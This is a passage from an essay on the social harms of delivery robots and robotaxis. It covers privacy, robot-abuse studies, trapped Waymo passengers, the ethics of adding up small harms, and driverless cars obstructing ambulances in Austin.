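Another objection is that being watched changes how people behave even if nobody keeps the recording. The EDPB suggests that people near smart glasses might become less spontaneous and conform more. This is plausible, but the board gives no measurements. Oonagh's fear is evidence of a change in behaviour, but it came after a million people had watched her, so it can't show what a camera that stores nothing would do. Researchers could test this by comparing how people behave on the same street with and without such a camera.

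The two views lead to different remedies. Prompt deletion solves most of the problem if the harm comes from the collection itself, but if people are uneasy about being watched, it helps only if they know about it and believe it. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, wants glasses to make recording obvious with bright lights or sounds. That would give people a chance to object or walk away, although it might also make them feel more watched. This seems worthwhile for glasses, which record only some of the time. A light on a delivery robot would be on for the whole journey, so pedestrians would learn very little from it. A published limit on how long the company keeps video would be more useful.

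### Coco's robots and blind pedestrians

In April 2026 Coco announced that it would share data from its robots with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. According to *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026), the robots log each obstacle they meet, and the app warns users aloud about 10 metres before they reach it. A fallen scooter might stay on the map for six hours and building work for a week, while structural problems stay until the city fixes them. The next robot to pass checks whether the obstacle is still there, and users can report that it has gone.

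The plan covers all six of Coco's markets, in the United States and Finland. It could greatly help someone who would otherwise walk into a scooter that fell over that morning, which an old city map would not show. Coco also used its mapping data in Venice, Los Angeles, to find three places where new kerb ramps would connect the whole neighbourhood, and the city built them.

This is a hard case because a robot that warns one blind pedestrian about a scooter may then block the way of another. Gioino does not mention alerts about Coco's own robots, which would be an obvious addition. The plan also gives Coco a reason to keep more robots on the pavement, since they must visit places often to keep a map accurate to the minute.

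The plan need not intrude much on privacy, though, because the app only needs the location of obstacles, such as a scooter on the corner. Coco can share that and delete the video. Hoboken, New Jersey, took a similar approach in summer 2026 when it used robots to survey its pavements for accessibility. The city barred the robots from storing any personal information, according to the state's bicycle and pedestrian resource centre, NJDOT BPRC.

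A map of pavement obstacles can reveal where somebody sleeps if it records a tent in the same place every night. Coco's examples of obstacles are scooters, building work and missing ramps, and there is no sign that it plans to share the locations of tents. But a warning about a tent would be useful to a blind pedestrian, while the person inside would have good reason to want its location kept from the police. Coco could warn people nearby that something is blocking the way without recording what it is, and delete the entry within hours.

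## Robot abuse: what happens when people obstruct and attack machines

People also obstruct robots, and some hit, insult or steal from them. The kick in Philadelphia and the attempted theft in Hollywood look like ordinary property offences. But this behaviour can also harm people who had no part in the dispute. Somebody who stops a driverless car may frighten its passenger, and a robot that drives off to avoid abuse may get in someone else's way.

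### What counts as abuse, and who is harmed

"Robot abuse" means any mistreatment of a robot, whatever the reason. *How safe are service robots in urban environments?* (Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues, 2010) uses a narrower term, "bullying", for improper and violent behaviour "intended to cause damages or impede the robot operation". The broader definition is more useful for counting incidents, but the narrower one is more useful for deciding whom to blame because it considers intent. Li Gordon-Washington's reflex kick in Philadelphia was abuse but not bullying, since she didn't intend to damage the robot or impede its operation.

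The owner usually suffers first, through repairs and lost work. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) points out that a robot can't do its job while someone is blocking it, even if nobody damages it, and that a heavy robot may fall on someone if pushed over. Staff are at risk too. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to prepare for violence by bystanders when they take robots out of the laboratory.

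Another worry is that someone who gets used to mistreating robots might go on to mistreat people. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) suggests that sexual insults aimed at a robot with a female persona could reinforce the speaker's stereotypes about women. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) reports one such insult, aimed at a talking robot head with a feminine voice that the researchers put in a large British church for three days. They had programmed it to end a conversation if visitors kept straying from the subject of the church. When it did this to one group, a member called it "a whore". The incident doesn't show that the speaker treated any woman worse afterwards, and researchers would have to follow people over time to find out.

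Abuse might also harm the robot itself, but only if the robot has some kind of experience or interests, and none of these studies offers evidence that it does. Nishiwaki and colleagues discuss a weaker view, that robots deserve protection because abusing them harms people by upsetting witnesses, corrupting the abuser or interrupting useful work.

### Children in a Japanese shopping mall

Salvini's team watched how people treated robots at a public demonstration in South Korea. Young people were extremely curious and quite often aggressive. The observations were preliminary, and a demonstration invites people to test a machine, so we can't infer how people would treat a robot that passed their home every day.

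Dražen Brščić and colleagues later looked more closely at how abuse develops by sending a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping complex in Osaka. It politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and if they didn't, it went in the opposite direction. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, groups of unsupervised children deliberately blocked its path. Some went on to kick and punch it, one called it "idiot" eight times, and a couple of times a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

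The robot was easy to trap because it gave way to people. If it always gives way, a few children standing on different sides can keep it from moving, and they have little reason to stop because nothing unpleasant happens to them.

The researchers then built a statistical model of the abuse and used it to plan the robot's escape. The model estimated the chance of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how many pedestrians were nearby, and whether the people around the robot were taller than 1.4 metres, a rough way to tell adults from children. When the risk was high, the robot moved toward a busier area or a taller person, because the abuse happened mainly when no adults were near.

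This reduced the abuse, but Nishiwaki and colleagues note that the robot had to interrupt its task to escape. The method could also shift the problem onto the uninvolved adults the robot approaches. On a narrow pavement, a robot that seeks out a crowd would add to the obstruction. Adults in wheelchairs often sit below 1.4 metres, so the height rule might lead the robot to treat them as children and avoid them when they wanted its help.

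### The children's own reasons

In a second study at the same mall, researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% described it as human-like and only 13% as machine-like. About half thought their actions were stressful or painful for it. According to Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* (2015), about eight of the children (35%) said they abused the robot because they enjoyed it, about five (22%) because they were curious about how it would react, and about four (17%) because they were following other children.

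The interviews count against the idea that children hit robots only because they think of them as objects. Making a robot look more obviously hurt might therefore give some children the reaction they wanted. But the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Children who left it alone may have thought it just as human-like, or more so. Without their answers, we can't tell whether seeing a robot as human-like makes abuse more or less likely.

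### Robots that object

Nishiwaki and colleagues tested whether a robot could stop children from blocking it by acting angry. They brought 23 children aged seven to nine into a room where a robot drove back and forth, supposedly on patrol. A student showed each child how to get in its way, encouraged them to try, and then went to a corner. Each child met the robot four times, and it wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem to be a different robot. In one meeting it only asked the child to move, and in the other three it imitated fury, quiet anger or a scolding adult.

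The children blocked the robot an average of 4.65 times when it acted polite and 2.91 times when it acted furious, a drop of about 37%. Quiet anger and scolding made no clear difference. Acting furious did not significantly reduce the total time children spent blocking the robot, apparently because a few kept blocking it for a long time whatever it did. One child lay down in front of it and pretended to sleep.

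The experiment was artificial, since an adult had invited the children to misbehave and each child was alone, whereas the trouble in the mall came mostly from groups. Still, the experiment suggests that a robot can discourage some children if it reacts strongly enough. Nine of the 23 children called the furious robot scary, which may be why its reaction worked, though the researchers did not measure fear directly.

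A frightening robot could also disturb people who have done little or nothing to it. The furious version raised its voice, spun on the spot and swung its arm, which would be a nuisance to the neighbours on a residential street at night. The robot could also stay angry after the child who blocked it had left. Its program raised an anger score by two points a second while someone blocked the robot and lowered it by half a point a second when nobody did. A child had to block it for about 33 seconds to reach mild anger at 65 points, but the score took 70 seconds to fall from its maximum of 100 back below that level. If a second child stepped in front of the robot during that time, it would react angrily to her at once because of what the first child had done. Nishiwaki and colleagues recommend a slower build-up in real use, and trying other methods first. They leave open whether robots should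 ever show anger towards people, and who would be responsible if one badly frightened a child.

### Students and a free cookie

Adults abuse robots as well. *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) was a study of why people turn down generous offers. At a university in New Zealand, either a young man or a 58-centimetre humanoid robot on a table called out to passers-by and offered them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. A researcher sitting a few metres away secretly controlled the robot. The passers-by did not know they were in a study, so they probably behaved more naturally than they would have in a laboratory.

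The researchers counted 388 people who noticed the robot and walked on, but only 17 who did this to the man. The final analysis included 116 people who had responded to the robot's offer and 108 who had responded to the man's. On these numbers, about three quarters of the people who noticed the robot ignored it, compared with about one in seven for the man.

Twenty-one people took cookies from the robot without waiting for an offer, and nine handled it uninvited, eight of whom pressed its power button repeatedly. Nobody did anything similar to the man. When the robot objected with lines such as "Do not touch me", two people quickly left, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters had to stop them. At most 30 of the more than 500 people who noticed the robot abused it, and taking a cookie it was about to give away is a very mild form of theft.

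Lebrun and colleagues seem too harsh when they class ignoring the robot as antisocial. People do nothing wrong by walking past strangers handing out leaflets, and they owe a machine less politeness than a person. For a student who was busy or uneasy, the robot's call was a minor annoyance. Some people turned round or kept more than ten metres away from it, which meant a detour for a few of them. The experiment therefore also recorded a robot interfering with people, although the researchers treated only people's interference with the robot as a problem.

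In the church, too, children and adults touched the robot's face, and one visitor tried to roll its head. But the crowd watching it also disrupted the flow of people through the building, and one visitor did not want it to speak because it might spoil the quiet for others. Blair and colleagues relied on one observer's notes and did not report how often any of this happened. Their observations are useful mainly because they include people who never wanted to use the robot, whom a study of its users would have missed.

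### Does it matter how human the robot looks?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people one of three short videos of humans abusing robots. In the first, a man broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell, and in the third, they hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid. Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (4.19 on average) and the humanoid (4.12) than about the spider (3.04). Software that analysed their faces through a webcam detected the most anger in those watching the two-legged robot, which viewers also found the eeriest.

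In their written answers, people who watched the spider tended to discuss damage and engineering, while those who saw more human-like robots were more inclined to condemn the abuser's character. If this holds outside the study, onlookers may disapprove less of someone who kicks a delivery robot, which looks like a cool box on wheels, than of someone who kicks a humanoid.

However, each video showed a different kind of abuse, so viewers may have reacted to the kicking rather than to the robot's shape. The study also measured how people felt while watching videos, not whether they would step in. In the mall, children hit a robot that most of them thought was human-like, so a human appearance doesn't guarantee protection.

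### Passengers trapped in robotaxis

In autumn 2024 a woman riding in a Waymo in San Francisco posted a video of two men standing in front of the car and asking for her phone number. She was stuck until they moved. The men were bothering her rather than the car, but they could keep her there because the car would not drive at them.

This is the same problem as with the polite robot in the mall, except that the car has a person inside. A car that reliably stops for pedestrians is much safer for them, but people also learn that they can stop it whenever they like. Two men could block a human driver too, but the driver might reverse, turn round or persuade them to move, and the men would be less sure that the driver would stay put.

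Programming the car to push forward would be a bad solution, because it can't reliably tell a harasser from a confused pedestrian, and a mistake could kill someone. It would be safer to let the car reverse or turn away when the road behind it is clear, and then head for a busier place, as Robovie did in Osaka. Escape makes more sense for the car than for Robovie, because taking the passenger away from danger is part of the car's job. But if the car is boxed in, the passenger still needs a remote operator who answers quickly and can call the police.

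One video can't show how often this happens, but a company could count the trips on which someone deliberately blocked an occupied car and record how long each delay lasted. It would help to separate cases where the passenger was the target from those where the person in the road objected to the car. The passenger may be equally frightened in both, but someone who objects to the car may not have thought about the passenger at all.

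### Vandalism

Most evidence about vandalism comes from striking individual cases. In 2015 vandals in Philadelphia tore the head and arms off hitchBOT, a robot that relied on strangers for rides. It had crossed Canada and toured Germany, but Strait and colleagues note that it lasted only two weeks in the United States. In February 2024 a crowd celebrating Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown burned an empty Waymo robotaxi, and in June 2025 people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

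These cases show that people attack robots and driverless cars in public, but they don't show how often. Thousands of uneventful trips go unreported for every burning car in the news, and a kick that leaves no dent may never become public. Operators could estimate the rate much better, because their machines carry cameras and they know how many trips each one makes. If they published the number of deliberate attacks per thousand trips and the cost of repairs, readers could tell whether vandalism is a serious expense or a rare annoyance. These figures would be more useful alongside a count of how often the same robots blocked people.

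### Misconduct or protest?

One interpretation is that these attacks are plain misconduct. The children in the mall mostly wanted fun or a reaction, and the students who kept pressing the power button were laughing. Neither group seems to have had a grievance against the robot.

Strait and colleagues studied 40 adult Twitter users who had written to one of two well-known humanoid robots, half of them abusively. They examined 50 of each person's tweets from around the same time. Those who had abused a robot were abusive in 15% of these tweets, compared with 3% for the rest. This suggests that people who insult robots tend to be unpleasant in general, though the researchers acknowledge that they may just have been going through a bad period. Neither robot had kept anyone awake or blocked their pavement, so we can learn little from the study about neighbours who attack a machine after months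 of disturbance.

Some attacks can also be seen as protest by people who bear the nuisance and had no say in it. The residents who blocked Waymo's cars in Santa Monica fit this description best, since the cars they stopped were the ones disturbing them. Blocking a car is also easy and gets a response, while most of Gordon-Washington's ten phone calls got none.

A grievance can explain an attack without justifying it. Standing in front of an empty car for a few minutes does little damage and shows the company that people object. Stopping an occupied car makes the passenger suffer for a decision about where to charge it, and burning one endangers everyone nearby. Attacks on robots during a protest aren't always about robots. The Los Angeles crowd was angry about immigration raids, and the cars may have been targets because they belonged to a large technology company, carried cameras, or were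 simply there with no driver to object.

The studies support the view that attacks on robots are misconduct better than the view that they are protest. This is partly because researchers have mostly studied robots that were new to the people who met them. New robots attract curiosity and teasing, and people have had little time to resent them. Nobody has established a motive in many cases, such as the kick that knocked over a delivery robot in Philadelphia. Operators could test the protest explanation by comparing attacks in places with many and few complaints, or before and after they make a fleet quieter. If attacks fell when the noise did, that would be good evidence that at least some attackers had been objecting to the noise. Reducing the nuisance might then protect the robots better than adding cameras or giving them an angry voice.

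## How small harms add up, and whether they should be added

A thirty-second delay on the pavement is trivial, and so is one unwanted email, but robots and AI agents can cause a great many of both. People who want companies and governments to take small harms seriously usually point to the cumulative burden, which is the total harm from many small events across a population or over one person's life. Estimating it is mostly arithmetic. Philosophers disagree about how much the total matters, because some doubt that seconds lost by thousands of different people ever amount to a serious loss.

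### An invented fleet

The simplest formula for a year's burden is:

burden = events × people affected per event × severity × duration

Health researchers measure severity on a scale from 0, for full health, to 1, for death. Giving a delay a severity of 1 would mean that an hour stuck behind a robot is as bad as losing an hour of life. This is much too high, but it is a useful starting point because it counts delays as heavily as the scale allows.

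Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 makes 40 trips a day, and one trip in 200 delays one person by 30 seconds. (All these numbers are invented.) The fleet then causes 73,000 delays a year, or about 608 hours in total.

Suppose a different system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years. The expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is 4 years of life per year, or about 35,000 hours. Simple addition therefore favours preventing the disaster over preventing the delays by a factor of about 58, even though the robots delay 200 people every day and the disaster will probably not happen in any given century.

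The result could change if some of the numbers were different:

| Change to the example | Delays, hours a year | Disaster, expected hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 608 | 35,000 |
| 58 times as many robots | 35,300 | 35,000 |
| Ten times as many robots, and delays of three minutes | 36,500 | 35,000 |
| A disaster with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance | 608 | 350 |
| An hour of delay is a tenth as bad as an hour of lost life | 61 | 35,000 |

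The probability of the disaster is the least certain number in the comparison. Researchers could check the rate of delays by counting them on the street, but they can't check a 1 in 10,000 chance that way. If the true figure is 1 in a million, the delays do more expected harm than the disaster. The size of the disaster matters just as much. If it would kill a million people instead of a thousand, the fleet would need more than 57 million robots to do as much expected harm.

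The formula also leaves things out. If one delay in a hundred made somebody miss a bus and wait 20 minutes for the next, that would add about 243 hours, or 40% of the original total. (Small failures might also help to cause large ones, which is a separate question.)

Even a correct total does not show what to work on first. A software change that halved the delays would save about 300 hours a year. Cutting the disaster's probability by just under 1%, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,090, would do as much good. The better choice depends on which is easier, and an engineer may know how to halve the delays in an afternoon while nobody knows how to make the disaster less likely.

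### Traffic noise in healthy life-years

Governments already add up small harms from traffic noise. According to the European Environment Agency's *Environmental noise in Europe* (2025, corrected March 2026), people in Europe lose 1.5 million years of healthy life annually to noise from roads, railways and aircraft. This noise contributes to 73,000 early deaths a year, severely annoys almost 16.9 million people over the long term and severely disturbs the sleep of about 4.6 million.

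Someone can lose one healthy life-year by dying a year early or by spending a longer period in worse health. To calculate the loss from worse health, researchers multiply the number of people with a condition by its disability weight, a severity score from 0 to 1. The EEA uses weights of 0.011 for severe annoyance and 0.010 for sleep disturbance, which were developed for the World Health Organization (WHO). Someone whose sleep is badly disturbed for 50 years therefore loses as much as someone who dies six months early. Across Europe, these weights give a total of about 186,000 healthy life-years lost to annoyance and 46,000 to sleep disturbance.

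Annoyance and disturbed sleep together make up only about 15% of the corrected total, and early deaths account for most of the rest. Noise is a slightly misleading example of small harms adding up, because most of the burden comes from small increases in the risk of a very serious harm. People who live with long-term noise of 55 decibels outside their homes have about a 6% higher risk of early death than people without that exposure. Nobody can say which deaths the noise caused, but a small increase in risk across tens of millions of people causes thousands of early deaths.

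The split used to look very different. *Development of the WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* repeats an older estimate for western Europe, in which sleep disturbance and annoyance accounted for more than 90% of about 1.7 million lost years. The estimates differ partly because they cover different areas and the new one counts many more causes of death, but the weights have also fallen. The old weight for disturbed sleep was 0.07, seven times the current one. If EEA still used it, the same 4.6 million people would account for about 324,000 lost years instead of 46,000.

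The old disability weight came from expert judgement. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* (Charalampous, Maas and Haagsma, 2024) based the new ones on a survey of 4,056 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Each person read 13 pairs of short descriptions of imaginary people and chose the healthier person in each pair. The resulting weight for severe annoyance was level with that for well-controlled asthma.

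Asking the public is probably fairer than asking a few experts, but the question was about health, and someone can be healthy and still miserable about the noise outside. Charalampous and colleagues also point out that they described sleep disturbance in general, while noise studies usually measure severe disturbance. Both problems could make the new weights too low.

Nobody seems to have measured a weight for being held up by a robot. We can try the weight for disturbed sleep on a case in Santa Monica, where the city had statements from 12 residents about Waymo's charging lots. If we assume that all 12 had severely disturbed sleep for a year, they lost 0.12 healthy life-years between them, or about 1,050 hours. That is more than the invented fleet's 608 hours, even when every delay is given the maximum severity. Two noisy lots could therefore do more harm than a thousand robots that briefly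 get in the way, because a sleep problem lasts all year.

On the current weights, 91 people who are severely annoyed for a year count as much as one person who dies a year early. A health agency needs some such exchange rate to compare noise with other risks. But whether any exchange rate between annoyance and death is acceptable is an ethical question that surveys can't settle.

### Headaches, dust specks and the case for adding

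In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Norcross (1997) uses a deliberately unpleasant example to defend adding up small harms. A vast number of people have fairly minor headaches, which will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Norcross argues that the killing is permissible if there are enough headaches. He is writing for consequentialists, who judge an act by how good its results are compared with the alternatives.

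Norcross argues through a chain of comparisons. One death is less bad than some large number of people suffering mutilation. Further along, many broken ankles are less bad than a much larger number of sprained ankles, which are less bad than an enormous number of mild headaches. If every link holds, and "better than" carries over from one link to the next, then one death is less bad than enough headaches. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny a link or deny that "better than" carries over, and Norcross thinks both are harder to believe than the conclusion.

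A thirty-second delay could be another link in the chain. If each delay has a severity of 1, about 42 million of them equal the 40 years that one person loses by dying. With the weight for severe annoyance, it takes about 3.8 billion. Norcross's view therefore implies that enough brief delays can outweigh a death, but the invented fleet would need 576 years to cause even 42 million of them.

Norcross also argues that most people already accept trades like this. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, yet few people think the government must impose one, even though the main benefit of faster driving is convenience. He considers whether road deaths differ from the killing in his example because the victims chose to take the risk or benefited from the roads, but some victims are children and others are pedestrians. A more promising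 difference is that the government lets people die on the roads but doesn't kill them. Norcross replies that this difference would be enough only if killing one person were worse than letting any number die.

A second paper by Norcross, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), uses risk to connect headaches with deaths. Norcross argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. He also argues that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. Together, these claims imply that one death is better than five million such headaches. The second claim is the most open to doubt, but people often take small risks for small benefits, such as hurrying across a busy road to save thirty seconds.

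Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning about catastrophic AI, took the numbers much further. He asked whether it would be better for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. This number is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, with more than 7.6 trillion layers. Yudkowsky later defended choosing the torture. *How bad is the torture option?*, a reader's reply, tries to equate the torture to a finite number of specks, assuming ten perceptions a second and treating each moment of torture as 524,288 times worse than a speck. After correcting the reply's count of moments, which is ten times too low, fifty years would equal about 8 quadrillion specks. That is a minuscule fraction of 3^^^3.

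*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends Yudkowsky's answer with a more gradual version of the chain. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees seems worse than one person in water at 200 degrees, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees seems worse still. Continuing like this leads to the conclusion that an enormous number of people in slightly uncomfortable water is worse than one person in water at 200 degrees. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to find a step at which a hundredth of a degree matters more than a hundred times as many victims. The blog post also warns against trusting our reactions to very large numbers, since people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

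A commenter on the post objects that agony differs in kind from discomfort, just as one gamma ray can displace an electron but a trillion radio waves can't. This is a reasonable point about what a single brain can feel, but the case for adding does not require the specks to combine into agony. In *Innumerate ethics*, Parfit (1978) answered a similar, older objection that suffering does not add up across people because nobody feels the sum. He thought this confused the experience of a harm with how bad it is that the harm occurs.

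These arguments can matter even for realistic numbers of people. If robots delayed everyone on Earth by thirty seconds, the lost time would equal 190 deaths at a severity of 1, or about two deaths at the weight for severe annoyance. Someone who adds up small harms would therefore prevent the delays rather than save one life. Many people would find that absurd, and some philosophers agree.

### The case for comparing people one at a time

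T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if he waits an hour for the match to finish, but the pain will continue until then. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

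This follows from Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object, and only on their own behalf. A viewer's strongest objection is that they missed fifteen minutes of football, and this doesn't become stronger because a billion others missed it too. Likewise, nobody delayed for thirty seconds has an objection as strong as that of someone who would die. So on Scanlon's view, no number of brief delays, spread over different people, outweighs one death.

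But this argument seems to apply too widely. If one person will die and a thousand others will lose their legs, comparing people one at a time appears to favour saving the one. Scanlon called his treatment of such cases "the part that seemed to me least satisfactory" in his book, as quoted in Zhang (2024), *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, takes a middle position, often called limited aggregation. Many people think we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but should save the one person if the others face only a very minor harm. Voorhoeve explains both judgements by adding up only the claims that are "relevant" to the strongest claim on the other side.

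Voorhoeve tests whether a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one by asking whether a person may avoid the smaller harm themselves instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. A person may save their own legs instead of a stranger's life, so losing one's legs is relevant to a death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches counts against a death. A thirty-second delay on a pavement clearly fails the test too, so Voorhoeve agrees with Scanlon that such delays can't outweigh a death. Unlike Scanlon's view, Voorhoeve's allows many of these delays to outweigh one slightly worse inconvenience, such as a five-minute delay.

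Limited aggregation matches what many people believe, but it is vulnerable to the chain argument. Somewhere between losing one's legs and having a headache, there must be a harm that can be weighed against a death and a slightly milder one that can't, and it is hard to see why such a small difference should matter so much. Defenders can reply that every view on aggregation has some implausible consequence, and that this one is easier to accept than killing someone to cure headaches.

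Risk makes both Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's views harder to apply. In the fleet example, nobody is certain to die. Suppose the robots and the possible disaster are in the same city of one million people, and everyone there is equally likely to be a victim. Each year, each resident loses about two minutes of expected life to the risk of disaster and about two seconds to delays caused by the robots. If residents' objections depend on their prospects beforehand, the objection to the disaster is also small, and the delays may be weighed against it. If the objections depend on what actually happens, a thousand people may lose 40 years each, and no number of delays can outweigh that.

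Judging by prospects fits ordinary policy better. Almost anything a city permits on a large scale, including buses, will eventually kill somebody, and a rule that no amount of convenience can justify a death would forbid most of it. But judging by prospects also brings back much of the adding that Scanlon wanted to avoid.

### When no single act does noticeable harm

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. The torturers then switch to pressing a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, but now no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

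Parfit thinks these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together hurt people. This reasoning applies well to the thousand operators who each send one polite email to the same person. None of them can excuse the email just by saying that it took only twenty seconds to read, at least if they know what the others are doing.

Parfit's torturers example shows that small contributions to a harm can matter when they reach the same victim, which Scanlon could also accept. It does not show that brief delays can outweigh a death, because each of Parfit's victims ends up in severe pain, while a thousand people who are each delayed once end up only thirty seconds late.

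Joel Feinberg considers how the law should handle a similar problem in *Harm to Others* (1984). He calls pollution an accumulative harm, because the exhaust from one car may hurt nobody while the exhaust from thousands makes the air dangerous. A ban on harmful acts wouldn't apply to any individual driver, and a ban on driving would be too disruptive. He proposes that the state decide how much total pollution is tolerable and then regulate who may contribute to it.

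A city that limits the number of robots on a street could divide the permits among companies in the same way. But Feinberg's account provides no way to weigh delays against deaths. It gives the state a reason to act once the contributions add up to a real harm, and brief delays to different people may never add up to one.

### Spread and concentration

The invented fleet's 608 hours of delay could be distributed very differently among residents. Suppose that 300 wheelchair users in the city of one million bear a tenth of the delays. Each of them would be delayed about 24 times a year, or twice a month. Everyone else would be delayed about once every 15 years, and most would hardly notice the robots. The total would be the same if the delays fell evenly.

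At 30 seconds each, 24 delays take about 12 minutes a year, which is more than the two minutes of expected life that each resident loses to the disaster. If an hour of delay is at least 18% as bad as an hour of lost life, a wheelchair user has more to gain from better robots than from preventing the disaster, even though the disaster is 58 times worse for the city as a whole. An ordinary delay is not nearly that bad. But someone who has to turn a wheelchair round and find another kerb ramp probably loses more than the average 30 seconds. If each delay took five minutes, the total would be about two hours a year, and the threshold would fall below 2%.

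Scanlon can accept adding up harms within one person's life. A wheelchair user who is blocked twice a month can object to the total burden on their own life without counting other people's thirty-second delays. Victoria Benchuk's son in Santa Monica woke two to four nights a week, according to his mother. Over a year that would be between 104 and 208 nights, which is a serious loss for one child even if harms to different people should not be added together.

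Adding up harms within one life also has critics. Norcross discusses an argument about extremely long lives that Larry Temkin took from Stuart Rachels. However long the life is, it seems better to have a mildly sore hangnail throughout than to be tortured for two years. If so, a trivial pain never adds up to a terrible one, even for the person who feels all of it. Norcross replies by building up two lives in stages. At each stage a person could reasonably be indifferent between the options, yet one life ends up with the torture and the other with the hangnail. He concludes that neither life is better overall.

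Even if Temkin is right, his argument does little to defend a company whose robots keep blocking the same people. His example compares a hangnail with torture, but the wheelchair user only has to show that repeated delays add up to something serious, even if it is less bad than torture. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", whom Norcross also discusses, illustrates this weaker claim. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and gets $10,000 each time he moves up one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he keeps moving up, but at 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

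When delays fall mostly on a few people, those who add up harms and those who refuse to add them also have different reasons to care about where robots wait. Suppose keeping a company's robots off kerb ramps would make them block other pedestrians more often and raise the total delay from 608 to 700 hours. Scanlon would probably favour the change because it helps wheelchair users, who have the strongest complaint. Norcross would favour it only if delays are worse for wheelchair users than for others. They very likely are, so Scanlon and Norcross would probably both favour the change, but a company that counted only hours would reject it.

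A company that counted only delays could mistake an increase in harm for a decrease. Someone who meets a blocked ramp twice a month may start to avoid the street, and then the shops on it. The company would then record fewer delays and calculate a smaller burden, although that person would be worse off. To notice this, a city would have to ask people where they no longer go.

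## Whether small failures warn of large ones or build up to them

Small failures might matter beyond the harm they do themselves, because they might be connected to severe ones in two ways. The warning claim is that small failures are evidence of severe ones to come, as squealing is evidence that brakes may soon fail. The build-up claim is that small failures accumulate and help cause severe ones, as years of heavy lorries can crack a bridge.

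Small failures may warn of large ones, build up to them, or do both, and the two claims call for different responses. A company should investigate even a handful of small failures if they are warnings, but if they build up to large ones, it has to reduce their number, even if it already understands each one. Driverless cars are a good test of both claims because they have stopped in the wrong place many times, sometimes in front of ambulances.

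### A stalled car in front of an ambulance

A driverless car that freezes for two minutes on an empty street at 3 a.m. does almost no harm. If the same car, running the same software, freezes for two minutes in front of an ambulance, a patient could die.

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 at a bar in Austin, Texas. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a nearby street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route, according to The Austin Chronicle. A police officer drove the car into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. Captain Christa Stedman of the local emergency medical service told The Texas Tribune that the blockage happened "without a significant impact to patient care or overall response operations". Her statement is credible, partly because other responders were already there.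 The police chief said that officers and paramedics had responded within 57 seconds, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

But the reassurance seems to cover only that first car. Minutes later, firefighters reported four or five Waymos stacked up at a nearby junction, with ambulances queuing behind them. Crews used hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after somebody contacted Waymo's remote staff. The city had also expected the company to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but an ambulance commander said the zone Waymo set up was "significantly smaller".

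Emergency crews have complained about driverless cars for years. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had counted 55 episodes of interference in six months, according to KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023). Jeanine Nicholson, then the city's fire chief, said it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles". Police in Austin have noticed since July 2023 that the cars follow traffic lights better than they follow an officer's directions. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, reversed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Paige Ellis, an Austin council member, explicitly treated such incidents as a warning of worse ones, saying the question was when one would turn deadly, not whether it would.

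The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, took a similar view. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. It called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "edge cases", situations so unusual that developers could hardly have prepared for them. The agency demanded meetings by the end of the month. But it had not opened a formal investigation, and it was unclear how it would punish a company, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

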